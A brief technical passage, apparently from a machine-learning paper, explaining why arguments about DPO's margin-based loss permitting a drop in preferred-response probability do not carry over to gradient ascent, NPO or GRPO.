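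The arguments based on the DPO objective mostly don't apply here. DPO permits a decline in the preferred response's probability because its loss depends only on the margin. Gradient ascent and NPO have no margin, and GRPO directly rewards a higher probability for each correct answer, so a decline under GRPO goes against its objective. The KL identity still holds, but as in DPO, it doesn't show whether the correct answers gain or lose probability.
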